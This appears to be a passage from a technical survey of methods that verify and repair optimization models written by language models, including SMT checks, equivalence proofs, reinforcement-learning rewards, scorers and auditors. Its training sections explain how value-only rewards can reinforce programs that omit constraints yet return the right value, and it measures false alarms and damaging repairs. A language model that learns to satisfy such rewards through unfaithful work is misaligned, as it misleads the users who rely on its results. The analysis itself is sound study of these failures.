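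Some questions about a large model can be answered using only a small part of it. The machine limit and x ≥ 0 are enough to prove that the plant's brackets never exceed 10, because other constraints could only rule out more plans. If the small part allows a violation, however, the rest of the model may still forbid it, so ORSMT has to extend the violation to a complete plan before reporting it. In one large model, checking a single rule took 5,656 seconds with all the constraints and 2.6 seconds with a selection of them. Selecting constraints makes individual rules easier to check, but full searches decided only 13% of such questions in models with 100,000 to a million constraints, and none in larger ones.

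### When both models omit the same rule

If the plant's formulation and code both lack the assembly limit, all three searches find nothing. ORSMT correctly proves that the two models agree, but the plant still gets a plan for 10 brackets.

Outputs in the study often had wrong answers despite proved agreement. Of the 7,867 outputs with proved agreement, only 4,588 returned the reference answer. Errors in the references may explain some of the other 42%, but a language model that misreads a problem can easily copy its mistake from the mathematics into the code.

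Only a requirement taken from the description can expose such an omission. ORSMT represents each requirement as a source contract with three parts: a condition for when the rule applies, the rule itself, and the text that supports it. For the plant's assembly limit, the contract could be

```
applies:  always
rule:     x + y ≤ 8
text:     "the plant has 8 assembly hours a day"
```

A contract might say that a closed warehouse must ship nothing. For each contract, the SMT solver searches for a plan that the model allows and that meets the contract's condition but breaks its rule. Here, both the formulation and the code allow the plan (0, 10), in which the warehouse is closed but ships 10 units. ORSMT can therefore report that both omit the rule and identify the sentence that states it.

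The SMT solver cannot read that sentence, so something else has to turn it into x + y ≤ 8. ORSMT can take contracts from a benchmark's published formulation when its form is suitable. For ordinary text, a language model proposes them. If the language model writes x + y ≤ 80, a formal model that allows 80 hours will pass. If it treats the shift length as background and proposes no contract, there will be nothing to test. The proof can establish that the formal model satisfies the contract, but not that the contract matches the text.

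ORSMT leaves a requirement undecided if it has no translation, if the system cannot connect its terms to variables in the model, or if the SMT solver reaches no answer. A model with no contracts gets no certificate either. This is better than counting missing results as passes, because a user can look up the undecided requirements. A certificate covers only the contracts that someone wrote.

In an audit of 654 pairs of formulations and code, Zhang and colleagues tested 4,614 requirements, about seven per pair:

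| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All contracts hold | 293 |
| A requirement in the text fails | 54 |
| Only a symmetry rule fails | 75 |
| Undecided | 232 |

A symmetry rule is a modeller's convention, such as using machine 1 before an identical machine 2. It speeds up the search, but a faithful formulation may omit it. Some contracts came from published formulations, which contain choices that the descriptions do not require. This caused the 75 failures in that row, so they are not evidence of semantic errors.

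Language models also did poorly when they compared formal models with the text directly. Given 1,452 formal models and their optimal plans, a reviewer told only in general terms to check each requirement flagged just 20. When told to make a comparison for every constraint, it flagged 410 of the 576 models with wrong answers, but also 373 of the 876 with right ones.

#### A tour company that buys nothing

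One of the paper's worked cases, from MAMO's easy set, shows the two kinds of check in sequence. A company chooses whole numbers of four tour packages, which cost 100, 200, 300 and 400 dollars. The problem limits the first two packages to 50 in total and the last two to 80. It also sets a minimum quality score for each pair:

```
0.6a + 0.8b ≥ 20
0.7c + 0.9d ≥ 30
```

The smallest Qwen model left both quality rules out of its formulation and its code. The formulation also lacked the limit of 80, which the code contained. The formulation and the code had the same best plan, which was to buy nothing at a cost of zero.

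Comparing the formulation with the code showed that 81 units of the third package satisfied the formulation but not the code. Adding the code's limit of 80 to the formulation made the two agree. The best plan was still to buy nothing, because neither included the quality rules. With those rules added to both, the best plan was to buy 34 units of the first package and 43 of the third for 16,300 dollars. This matches the published answer, and an exact search found nothing cheaper.

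A cost of zero might have made the company suspicious anyway, but another case is less obvious. Both the mathematics and the code reduced a problem about matching three participants to three cars to two variables whose sum could not exceed 2. The code also wrongly restricted one variable to 0 or 1, and the searches found this difference. After the correction, ORSMT proved that the mathematics and code agreed, with an optimum of 2. The published answer is 3, and neither model included the participants' preferences.

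### Proofs against a reference formulation

An auditor that has a trusted reference formulation of the same problem does not need to translate individual requirements. It must determine how the two models' variables correspond and then check whether the new model preserves the reference's decisions, two steps that comparing optimal values skips.

*EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a linear mapping from the new formulation's variables to the reference's. The system solves the new formulation, maps its optimal plan across, and checks whether the result is feasible and optimal in the reference. It correctly accepts a formulation that states the plant's profits in another currency, since the plan is still 2 housings and 6 brackets, and it rejects the plan of 10 brackets. But it tests only one optimal plan for one set of numbers, so at profits of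 140 and 60 dollars it would accept a model without the assembly limit. It also works only on problems that have an optimal solution.

*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) keeps the language model's mapping but replaces the single plan with SMT searches like ORSMT's. At profits of 140 and 60 dollars, SOVER would still find (0, 10). It classified 2,173 of 2,178 pairs correctly, compared with 1,935 for EquivaMap. On the 243 pairs where someone had dropped constraints that did not affect the observed optimum, SOVER got 241 right and EquivaMap 197.

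SOVER depends on a correct mapping, and the mapping also takes most of the running time. The SMT search took 0.03 of the average 7.07 seconds per pair. On 150 nonlinear pairs, for which SOVER uses a different solver and allows small numerical tolerances, its only error came from an incomplete mapping. SOVER can leave capacities and prices as symbols, but it fixes the number of products or periods before it starts, so its proof does not extend to models of other sizes.

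#### Comparing models as graphs

*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the structure of two models without solving either. It represents each model as a graph with a node for each variable and each constraint, and links each variable to every constraint that contains it. For the plant, the housing node is labelled with the profit of 120, the assembly node with "≤ 8", and the links with the hours per unit.

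The comparison uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. Each node gets a colour based on its own data, then a new colour based on its neighbours and the links to them, and this repeats until the grouping of nodes by colour stops changing. If two graphs end up with different sets of colours, the models differ. Different graphs can end up with the same colours, but Wang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the nodes that share colours fall into separate groups of equal size, each containing every shared colour once. Identical trucks with separate routes could form such groups. In the plant's graph, every node has its own colour.

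The method is fast, averaging 32 seconds on models that no solver had yet solved, but it accepts only changes in the names and order of variables and constraints. For instance, Wang and colleagues deliberately count a model with added slack variables as a different formulation, even if the best plan stays the same. In a controlled test by Zhang and colleagues, a graph comparison detected all 562 models that had really changed but accepted only 36.6% of 787 equivalent pairs. Comparing optimal values detected 55.7% of the changed models and accepted 77.9% of the equivalent pairs.

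Ignoring names can also hide an error. Suppose a program swaps the words "housings" and "brackets" throughout. Its graph is identical to the correct one and its optimal value is 780 dollars, but its solution is to make 6 housings and 2 brackets, which needs 14 machine hours when the plant has 10.

#### A proof for every set of numbers

Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, aim for a proof that covers all possible data. They use Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof. Their definition requires four conversions between the reference and the new formulation:

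- from the reference's data to the new formulation's data
- from every feasible plan of the reference to a feasible plan of the new formulation
- from every feasible plan of the new formulation back to a feasible plan of the reference
- from the reference's objective values to the new ones, always keeping their order

Corresponding plans must also have corresponding values. For the plant in another currency, the conversions multiply the profits and the objective by 10 and leave the plans unchanged. No such conversions exist for the model without the assembly limit. In that model, a plan of 10 brackets earns 900 dollars, but the maximum profit in the reference model is 780. Rescaling 780 to 900 does not work, because the same scale must also fit a plant with 16 assembly hours, where the maximum profit is exactly 900 in both models.

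The plant only illustrates the definition. Robbins and colleagues intend the definition for much harder problems, because a conversion could simply solve an easy one.

An agent running on Claude Opus 5 translates both formulations and the data conversion into Lean, then tries to write the proof. FLARE accepts a pair only if the proof compiles with no skipped steps or new assumptions. On 54 pairs, it proved all 42 valid reformulations and none of the 12 invalid ones. Comparing optimal values gave the right answer on 83.3% of the pairs, and EquivaMap did so on 81.5%. A FLARE check took almost seven minutes and cost $1.18 on average.

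A failed proof is inconclusive, because the agent may have stopped before finding a proof that exists. Accuracy fell to 79.6% when DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced Opus 5. A completed proof can also be misleading if the Lean version differs from the original formulation. A doctoral student who read all 109 formalizations in the benchmark line by line found no such error, but these were textbook problems, not industrial models.

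Robbins and colleagues also gave Opus 5 the same definition and had it judge each pair without writing a proof. It was right on every pair in three runs, at about 5 cents each, so the Lean proof added certainty but no accuracy on this set. Opus 5's accuracy fell to 93.2% when it had to supply the unstated assumptions itself.

Checking all instances has found errors that tests on single instances missed. EvoCut had proposed extra constraints to speed up the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and had tested them on examples. One constraint banned three-city loops through the first city. This is harmless when there are more than three cities, but with exactly three, the loop is the whole trip, so the constraint rules out the correct answer. Robbins and colleagues found five invalid constraints of this kind.

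The table shows the methods applied to three versions of the plant's model, assuming that the language model matches the variables correctly and that SOVER uses the plant's actual numbers.

| Method | Assembly limit missing, profits of 140 and 60 | Profits in another currency | Extra row y ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| EquivaMap | accepts | accepts | accepts |
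| SOVER | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| ORGEval | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| FLARE | no proof | can prove | no proof |

The extra row would become an error if both capacities doubled, so FLARE's definition rules it out. EquivaMap and SOVER accept the row for the current numbers, but ORGEval rejects it because the row changes the graph.

#### Why the reference is usually missing

Benchmarks come with reference formulations, though some contain errors. When a company wants a faster version of a working model, FLARE suits the task well because the old model can serve as the reference.

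A manager who describes a new problem has no such model. A second formulation from a language model cannot replace it, because both formulations might omit the assembly limit, and SOVER or FLARE could then prove them equivalent.

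## Training models to formulate and to audit

A new problem has no reference formulation, but a developer can train a language model on problems whose answers are known. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each training problem several times, and a program gives every attempt a numerical reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that earned higher rewards, so it can discourage an error only if that error lowers the reward.

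### What the reward pays for

The SIRL model began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. *Solver-Informed RL* trained it on 10,000 problems, with a reward that has three parts in the first stage:

- 0.5 for putting the reasoning, mathematics and code in the required format
- 1 if the code runs
- 2 if the value is within 0.01 of the reference

The plant's programs would earn the following rewards, assuming that all of them use the right format:

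| Program | Profits of 120 and 90 | Profits of 140 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Runs without the assembly limit | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Faithful | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Giving a point for code that runs helps a model that cannot yet write working code, but it also rewards the model for turning a crash into a silent error. If the line that adds the assembly limit causes a crash, deleting that line raises the reward from 0.5 to 1.5.

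A second stage adds one point if the value is right and the program uses an advanced technique, such as yes-or-no variables, even if the problem doesn't need it. The plant's faithful linear program would earn 3.5, and the same program with a useless yes-or-no variable could earn 4.5.

The reference values can also be wrong, because they come from a language model. The model answers each problem under ten slightly different role descriptions, such as "optimization expert", and a vote selects one answer based on agreement about the optimal value, the direction of optimization, and the numbers of yes-or-no and other whole-number variables. If most of the ten answers left out the plant's assembly limit, the reference would be 900 dollars and the faithful program would lose two points.

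After training, 96% of SIRL's programs for IndustryOR ran, but only 33% returned the right value. Some of what the model had learned was specific to one solver. In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SIRL with Gurobi, which it was trained on, and with Pyomo, a Python modelling library that works with many solvers. On MAMO's complex problems, its accuracy was 79.3% with Gurobi and 2.7% with Pyomo. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) studies this kind of transfer. For a less familiar solver, its method first teaches the model the basic syntax with a small set of translated examples.

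### A changed mix of failures

PEARL, a system by Lu and colleagues, trains a 4-billion-parameter model to decide when to revise its own work. The model has up to eight turns in which it can run code, read the output, and either revise or finish. It never sees the reference value. The reward is 0.1 for using the code tool, 0.2 for a final program in the right format, and 1 for a value within 0.001 of the reference. A program gets no reward just for running, so a crash and a silent error that produces the wrong value get the same reward.

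The trained model averaged 69.7% accuracy across eight benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for the untrained model with the same tools. Crashes fell from 66.2% of all failures to 14.3%. After training, 53.4% of failures were programs that ran but returned the wrong value.

That last figure does not show that training caused more silent errors, because it is a share of a much smaller number of failures. Weighted by the number of problems in each benchmark, accuracy rose from 22.4% with direct prompting to 79.8% with PEARL. If the failure shares refer to the same runs, 1,000 problems divide roughly as follows:

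| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right value | 224 | 798 |
| Crashed | 514 | 29 |
| Ran but returned the wrong value | 72 to 262 | 108 |
| Other failures | up to 190 | 65 |

The upper limit of 262 is what remains after subtracting the right answers and the crashes. PEARL later corrected at least 574 failures, and the lower limit comes from the 12.6% of them that had been programs with the wrong value. Within these limits, the number of wrong values could have risen or fallen. Lu and colleagues describe the change as a shift in the mix of failures, not as evidence of more wrong values overall.

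*Solver-Informed RL* (SIRL) includes a penalty that keeps the model's mathematics and code from changing too quickly during training, and this penalty did produce more wrong values on some benchmarks. With the penalty, 88.1% of programs ran on OptMATH, up from 72.5%, but only 29.0% returned the right value, up from 27.5%. The share of all answers that ran but returned a wrong value therefore rose from 45.0% to 59.1%. That share also rose on IndustryOR, from 58% to 63%, but fell slightly on MAMO's complex problems. Many of the extra wrong values probably replaced crashes, so the model was no less accurate, but its users would see fewer warnings.

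### Paying for an unfaithful model

The wrong values in these counts earn no points for accuracy. A faulty program that returns the right value is a different problem, because it earns the full reward. PEARL turns rewards into training signals by comparing the eight attempts at each problem with one another:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that two of the eight attempts at the plant's problem are faithful, four omit the assembly limit and two crash, and that all eight earn the 0.3 for format and tool use. The advantages are then:

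| Attempts | Profits of 120 and 90 | Profits of 140 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 faithful | +1.62 | +0.54 |
| 4 without the assembly limit | −0.54 | +0.54 |
| 2 that crash | −0.54 | −1.62 |

When the profits are 140 and 60 dollars, training reinforces the program that omits the limit as strongly as the faithful one, and twice as often, because the model writes the faulty program twice as often. Training on other problems may correct this habit if the omitted limit is binding in them. The overall effect depends on how often an error leaves the value unchanged, and Li and Hai found that omitted constraints often do.

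Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with missing or unnecessary constraints can earn the full reward, but they do not measure how often this happens. In *STEPORLM*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that "correct final answers can reinforce flawed reasoning". They also train a judge of the reasoning process.

The evidence that value-based rewards produce unfaithful models is only indirect. The experts in the study by Li and colleagues found errors in about a fifth of the SIRL answers that had the right value. One would expect such errors if the reward had taught SIRL to get the right value by any means. But the original Qwen model may have made the same errors before training, and *SemOPT*'s smaller audit found few of them.

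A direct test would have experts examine answers that have the right value, from the same language model before and after training. It would also need a second copy trained on the same problems but graded on several sets of numbers for each. For the plant problem, a program would have to return 780 dollars at the original profits and 700 dollars at profits of 140 and 60. If the first trained copy produced more unfaithful formal models with the right value than the second did, the single-value reward would be the likely cause.

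### Probes that test the constraints

A reward can also test constraints directly. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) does this for vehicle routing, the problem of planning delivery routes under many rules. Its verifier fixes the generated model's decision variables to known solutions, called probes. A feasible probe obeys every rule, so the model must remain feasible. Each of the other probes breaks exactly one rule, so it must make the model infeasible.

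For the plant, a feasible probe could be 2 housings and 6 brackets. A model with the invented cap of one housing would reject this plan and fail the test. A probe of 10 brackets needs exactly 10 machine hours, so it breaks only the assembly limit. A model without that limit would accept the plan and fail the test, whatever the profits.

The probes do not test the objective, so *Beyond Objective Equivalence* combines them with differential testing, which compares the results of different programs. Probes can also miss an error if they are too far from the limit. A model that allowed 9 assembly hours would correctly reject 10 brackets, but a probe with 9 brackets would expose the error.

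Inserting a probe can be difficult in routing. Suppose a probe leaves one customer unvisited, and the verifier fixes only the routes in the probe. A faithful model might add another route to serve that customer and report a feasible solution. The verifier would then wrongly flag the model as lacking the rule that every customer needs a visit. To prevent this, the verifier also restricts which trips may start or end at the depot for some probes. The generated code also has to follow a naming convention so that the verifier can find the right variables.

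Whoever builds the probes must already know the rules. This requirement is easier to meet in training than in use, because a developer can write the rules for one type of problem once and generate many examples from them.

### One model that drafts and audits

Training can also target the audit. *Draft-and-Audit Reinforcement Learning for Optimization Modeling* (Min, Xu and colleagues) trains one model to work in two turns. In the first, the model writes a complete program. In the second, it checks the program against a fixed list of questions about constraints, numbers and variable types, and edits the program only if it finds a clear violation. It receives no solver output between the turns, so it has to find errors by reading.

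The reward is 1 if the final program gives the right value and 0 otherwise, and training applies it to both the draft and the audit. If the draft omits the plant's assembly limit and the audit adds it, the reward for reaching the correct value of 780 dollars makes both the faulty draft and the repair more likely. Min and colleagues expect this joint reward to encourage drafts that are easier to check, but it does not separately reward a correct first draft.

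The trained model has 7 billion parameters and averaged 68.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 67.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, it was trained on 80% of each benchmark and tested on the remaining 20%, so it could learn each benchmark's conventions, such as when to require whole units.

Running both the draft and the final program shows what the audit changed. On MAMO's complex problems, 32.6% of the drafts were silent failures, meaning they ran but returned the wrong value. After the audit there were none, but the share of programs with the right value rose by only 14.0 percentage points. Every answer was either right, a silent failure or an execution failure, so the share of execution failures must have risen by the other 18.6 points. The percentages fit a test set of 43 problems, in which the audit corrected six of 14 silent failures and turned the other eight into programs that failed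 to run.

This still helps users, who can see that a program has failed. But both kinds of failure earned zero, so the reward gave the model no reason to prefer a visible one, and the pattern may not appear elsewhere. On OptMATH, the audit corrected only 10.7% of the failed drafts. Min and colleagues report that the audit did not make any correct drafts wrong in the sets they analysed.

### A separate scorer

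*SemOPT* trains a second model to give a program a single numerical score, based on the program and the problem description. The scorer starts as Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Its training data come from 3,000 problems with known optimal values. For each problem, a language model writes several programs, and the system discards any that crash or are infeasible. It labels the remaining programs as faithful if they return the known optimal value and as wrong if they don't.

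The system then makes mutants of the programs labelled faithful, for instance by dropping a constraint, removing a cost or allowing fractions of a unit. It adds the mutants that still return a value to the set of wrong programs. These mutants are harder to recognise than many natural errors, because each differs from a program labelled faithful in only one place.

Training compares one faithful program with one wrong program for the same problem. If R is the scorer's output, the loss for the pair is

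```
loss = −log σ(R(faithful) − R(wrong)),   where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))
```

The loss is about 0.13 if the faithful program scores two points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the wrong program scores two points higher. Reducing the loss raises the faithful program's score relative to the wrong program's.

For each new problem, the system first writes one program and repairs any crash, with up to three attempts. The function σ converts the program's score to a number between 0 and 1. If that number is above 0.6, the system accepts the program. Otherwise, it starts a search.

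However, the pairwise loss does not determine what a score of 0.6 means. Adding the same amount to every score for one problem leaves the loss unchanged, so a good program for one problem can score lower than a bad program for another. In one inventory problem, *SemOPT* gave the correct formulation 0.56 and a wrong one 0.44. The scorer ranked them correctly, but neither would have passed the gate. The gate's threshold came from tests on a validation set.

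The search has three levels. The first chooses a strategy, such as a linear program with one variable per product, the second writes the mathematics, and the third writes the code. At each step, the language model proposes four ways to continue. The system completes one of them, scores the resulting program, and passes the score back to every choice that led to it. The next round follows the choices with the highest value of

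```
average score + 1.414 × √(log(visits to the previous choice) / visits to this choice)
```

The first term favours choices that have scored well, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. In the plant example, if programs with the assembly limit scored well, the search would move towards that version of the mathematics. If the strategy used a single variable for all units, the search could go back and change the strategy, whereas editing the constraints would not help.

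The table shows the share of problems with the right value. GPT-4.1 Nano wrote the programs in every version.

| Version | IndustryOR | MAMO, complex | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no scorer | 47.6% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| Trained scorer chooses among complete programs | 52.4% | 50.5% | 44.4% |
| Three-level search with an untrained scorer | 59.5% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Three-level search with the trained scorer | 64.3% | 82.9% | 66.7% |

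Most of the gain comes from the search, and training the scorer adds about five points. The paper's headline improvement of 7.6 points over the strongest alternative is measured by treating a problem as solved if any sampled program was right, but a user without the answer could not tell which program that was. When the scorer selects the program, the average improvement on these three benchmarks is 3.7 points.

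The gate avoids many language model calls with little loss in accuracy. On NL4OPT, the full system made about 10 calls per problem and scored 87.9%. Searching on every problem took about 27 calls per problem and scored 88.8%.

### What the scorer's labels miss

*SemOPT* calls the programs in its first group faithful, but it selects them by value match. At profits of 140 and 60 dollars, a program without the plant's assembly limit would join this group, and the scorer would learn to prefer it to programs with the wrong value.

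The mutants correct some of this. When the system deletes the assembly limit from a faithful program, it labels the result wrong even if the value stays at 700 dollars. The same omission can therefore receive opposite labels, depending on whether the language model or the system introduced it. Some mutants may be harmless, such as one that loses only a redundant row, but the system labels them wrong too.

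One small experiment suggests that the scorer does more than recognise programs that tend to return the right value. A program that required whole units of food, as its description did, scored 0.72. When the description was changed to allow fractions, the same program scored only 0.41. But this was a single example, and the text stated the requirement explicitly.

*SemOPT*'s audit of linear programs does not settle the question either. It tested the whole system, and the system's two false matches are too few to show whether the scorer can recognise such errors.

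A better test would use only programs that return the right value. The study by Li and colleagues contains thousands of these, which experts have already checked for errors. If the scorer scored the faithful programs above the faulty ones for the same problems, it would have learned something its value-based labels do not contain. If it did not, training a second scorer on labels from several sets of numbers per problem would show whether the labels caused the failure.

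## False alarms, repair and human review

A person has to check each flag an auditor raises, or a program has to act on it. If an auditor wrongly reports an error in a faithful formulation of the plant's problem, an automatic repair may break the formulation. A missed error may leave the plant with an impossible plan. Two studies from 2026 measured both risks for several auditors on the same models.

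### Six auditors on the same 192 models

Li and Hai compared their sound tests with the threshold rule and with language-model judges. The test panel had 132 mutants, twelve for each of eleven kinds of error, and 60 faithful models. Each judge read the problem and the formulation, then answered "correct" or "incorrect".

| Auditor | Mutants flagged | Faithful models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tests | 47.7% | 0.0% |
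| Threshold rule | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as judge | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash as judge, one answer | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash as judge, majority of five | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The best judge found almost twice as many mutants as the sound tests. Voting helped mainly by reducing its false alarms from 12 to 7 of the 60 faithful models. A version of the judge that reasoned longer wrongly flagged 18 faithful models and found no more mutants than voting did.

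Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall gives a rough overall score, which is zero for an auditor that flags everything. The five-vote judge scores 0.82, the sound tests 0.48 and the threshold rule 0.22. F1 is misleading because most of the 192 models in the panel are faulty. An auditor that flagged every model would have an F1 of 0.81, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge's F1 was only 0.82.

The comparison favours the sound tests in two ways. First, Li and Hai drew the 60 faithful models from those that had already passed the tests, so the tests could not raise a false alarm on them (though the tests also flagged none of the full set of 326). Second, the tests probably had a reference formulation, which a user with a new problem would not have. Their recall here is close to the 44.5% they reached earlier with a reference, and well above the 29.2% they reached without one.

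Twenty-four of the mutants only double the objective or add a redundant row, changes that the sound tests cannot detect. Excluding these mutants raises the tests' recall to 58.3%, but also raises the judge's to 97.2%.

A failed sound test comes with a proof that anyone can check. In one of Li and Hai's examples, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsens the objective from 3,540 to 3,890. No faithful model can behave this way, and a user can confirm the result by solving the model twice. The proof also identifies the number involved, though it assumes that every number has the right role.

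A judge's finding is only an opinion, and the judges' confidence was as high for false alarms as for correct findings. Most of the false alarms were about whole numbers.

### Alarms on pairs that agree

Zhang and colleagues compared ReLoop and Opt-Verifier on language-model outputs. ORSMT had already proved that the formulation and code differed in 1,905 of these outputs and agreed in the other 7,867.

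| Auditor | Differing pairs flagged | Agreeing pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReLoop, execution check | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Opt-Verifier, outline check | 86.9% | 58.2% |

These figures are scored against whether the formulation and the code agree, so they aren't ordinary recall and false-positive rates. Opt-Verifier's outline check instead compares the formulation with the problem. If the plant's formulation and code both omit the assembly limit, the pair counts as agreeing, and a correct alarm about the missing limit counts as false.

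Such cases could be common, because 3,279 of the agreeing pairs did not return the reference answer. But they cannot account for all of Opt-Verifier's alarms. Even if it had flagged all 3,279, its other 1,297 alarms would have fallen on 28% of the pairs that did return the reference answer.

Opt-Verifier's second check, which judges the solver's plan, flagged 7,001 of the 7,867 agreeing pairs. At least one of these alarms was wrong. A program had assigned five construction companies to five stores at a total cost of 34, and ORSMT proved that no assignment allowed by the model was cheaper. Opt-Verifier rejected the plan and proposed an alternative that it also priced at 34, but the costs it listed (4, 9, 12, 6 and 6) add up to 37.

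The ReLoop figures, including the earlier count of 1,090 faulty outputs that it passed, cover only its check that the code runs and returns an acceptable status. Its data tests gave a result for only 803 of the 18,204 outputs in the study. Among those, they flagged 324 of 375 differing pairs (86%) and 369 of at most 428 agreeing pairs (at least 86%). By this measure, the data tests did not distinguish the two groups, although some of their alarms may also have been right about the problem.

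### What a flag means when errors are rare

The chance that a flag is right depends on the auditor and on the base rate, the share of models that are faulty before the audit. If p is the base rate, then

```
share of flags that are right =
    recall × p / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))
```

The table applies this to 1,000 models, using Opt-Verifier's outline check and ReLoop's execution check. It takes the published rates as given, even though they come from different tests.

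| Auditor | 300 faulty: true flags | 300 faulty: false flags | 50 faulty: true flags | 50 faulty: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-Verifier | 261 | 407 | 43 | 553 |
| ReLoop | 29 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Five-vote judge | 280 | 82 | 47 | 111 |

If 300 of 1,000 models are faulty, about nine in ten of ReLoop's flags are right, so a user could trust them. A user could not trust its passes, because ReLoop passes 271 of the faulty models. That makes 28% of the models it passes faulty, hardly better than the 30% before the audit. Opt-Verifier's passes would be more reliable than its flags, since only 12% of the models it passes are faulty but only about four in ten of its flags are right.

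If a better language model wrote the formulations and only 50 were faulty, even the five-vote judge would raise more than twice as many false flags as true ones, though the judge would be no worse.

Li and Hai also ran the DeepSeek judge on 5,769 formulations that Qwen2.5-7B had written. It flagged 96.5% of those with a wrong value and 35.6% of those with the right value. Because about two thirds of the formulations had a wrong value, 84% of the flags were on formulations with wrong values. If only 50 in 1,000 formulations were faulty, the same rates would produce 48 true flags and 338 false ones, though some of the flags on formulations with the right value may be justified.

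### Repairs that break correct models

A false alarm does damage when a program acts on it, even if the program only discards the flagged model. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B write eight formulations for each of MAMO's easy problems and took the most common optimal value, which was right on 43.6% of the problems. When the threshold rule first removed the formulations it flagged, the figure fell to 29.8%. Filtering gained the right answer on 10 problems and lost it on 99, because it discarded so many correct formulations.

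Rewriting a flagged model carries a similar risk. Of the 18,204 outputs that Zhang and colleagues studied, 4,931 originally had the right value. After Opt-Verifier's repairs, 511 of these, about one in ten, no longer had it. The repairs were still worth making overall, because they corrected enough wrong answers to raise the number of right values to 7,070. The number of outputs whose formulation and code agreed fell from 7,867 to 4,612.

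In the repair step that Liu and colleagues describe for Opt-Verifier, an agent reads the auditors' comments and writes a revised formulation. The step has no rule for restoring the old version, so a correct formulation can be lost if the comments are wrong, as in the construction example.

Repairs can also change constraints without changing the optimal value. Zhang and colleagues found 256 outputs in which the constraints in the code fully matched those in the formulation, then compared each revised program with the original formulation. Revisions based on Opt-Verifier's feedback introduced differences in 161 of them, compared with 150 for ReLoop and 116 for ORSMT. Some of these differences may be improvements, because a program that corrects a mistake in the formulation also counts as different.

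### Rules for accepting a repair

Lian and colleagues would rather ReLoop miss some errors than damage correct models. ReLoop limits changes in the optimal value to 4%, and it restores the previous version and stops if a repair crashes the program or worsens the solver's status. It also blocks repairs that overwrite the input data, because Lian and colleagues had seen language models invent numbers while repairing code.

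In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ReLoop kept all 4,931 correct answers and raised the total to 5,760. But the 4% limit also blocks large corrections, including the one the plant needs.

ORSMT instead checks each repaired version by proof before accepting it. When the formulation and the code differ, it can rebuild either one from the other without a language model, but that still requires choosing which one to keep. In the IndustryOR problem where the formulation and code disagree about boats and planes, rebuilding either one produces a matching pair that returns a plan of 89 trains worth 623.

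ORSMT raised the share of outputs with both the right value and a formulation that agreed with the code from 25.2% to 40.2%, an increase of 2,720 outputs. It also kept every answer that was originally right, but its selection rule guaranteed this by preserving any finite value the original program returned and allowing a new value only where there was none.

About 2,380 of the added outputs had previously returned no finite value, and the other 340 or so had returned the right value but had a formulation and code that disagreed. The increase therefore includes no program that had returned a wrong finite value. If the plant's formulation included the assembly limit but its code omitted it, this rule would keep the 900-dollar result, although rebuilding the code from the formulation would give 780 dollars.

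A separate experiment without this protection is a better test of repairing silent errors. It used the 1,905 outputs whose formulation and code differed, and Qwen2.5-14B revised them for every method. ORSMT made five attempts at each output and chose a value shared by at least two of the checked candidates. It reached the correct value with matching formulation and code for 50.9% of the outputs, compared with 49.4% for Opt-Verifier and 44.8% for ReLoop. The lead over Opt-Verifier is within sampling error. With a single direct revision, ORSMT reached 46.4%.

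Zhang and colleagues also tried repairs based on a language model's comparison of each constraint with the description. Nearly half of the language model's 783 flags were on models that already had the right value. A second review after revision rejected most of the changes, and the system adopted 231. Of those 231 revised models, 134 already had the right value before revision, and 174 had it afterwards.

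### Limiting what a repair may change

OPT-Kraken, the system in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, limits how much each repair changes. It compares the requirements and data in the description with the formulation and the code, and links each suspected error to the text that reveals it. It then chooses the smallest sufficient repair, which may be a change to the code alone, a local change to the formulation and the matching code, or a complete rebuild.

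To make a local change to the formulation, OPT-Kraken writes a contract that specifies which parts the language model may edit, what the edit should achieve and what must stay the same. A fixed program checks that the edit respects these limits. The new version replaces the old one only if the code runs and the whole formulation passes an audit.

In one pet-food problem, the two products earn 0.65 and 0.45 dollars per unit after costs, but the formulation used 1.15 and 0.65. A contract for this error can let the language model change only those two coefficients. For the plant, a contract could let the model add the constraint x + y ≤ 8 but not change the profits or the machine limit.

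The table compares OPT-Kraken with three ways of prompting a language model to find and fix errors. All four started from the same 801 DeepSeek V4 Flash outputs, 44.8% of which had the right value.

| Repair method | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs made wrong | Right after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple prompt | 21.3% | 0.3% | 56.4% |
| One prompt with step-by-step checks | 25.6% | 2.8% | 57.7% |
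| Separate diagnosis, repair and audit | 26.7% | 8.4% | 55.8% |
| OPT-Kraken | 36.9% | 0.6% | 64.9% |

The method with separate stages corrected more outputs than the simple prompt but scored lower, because it introduced errors into about 30 correct outputs, while the simple prompt did so in only one. It made as many language-model calls as OPT-Kraken and processed as much new text, so extra computation does not explain OPT-Kraken's lead.

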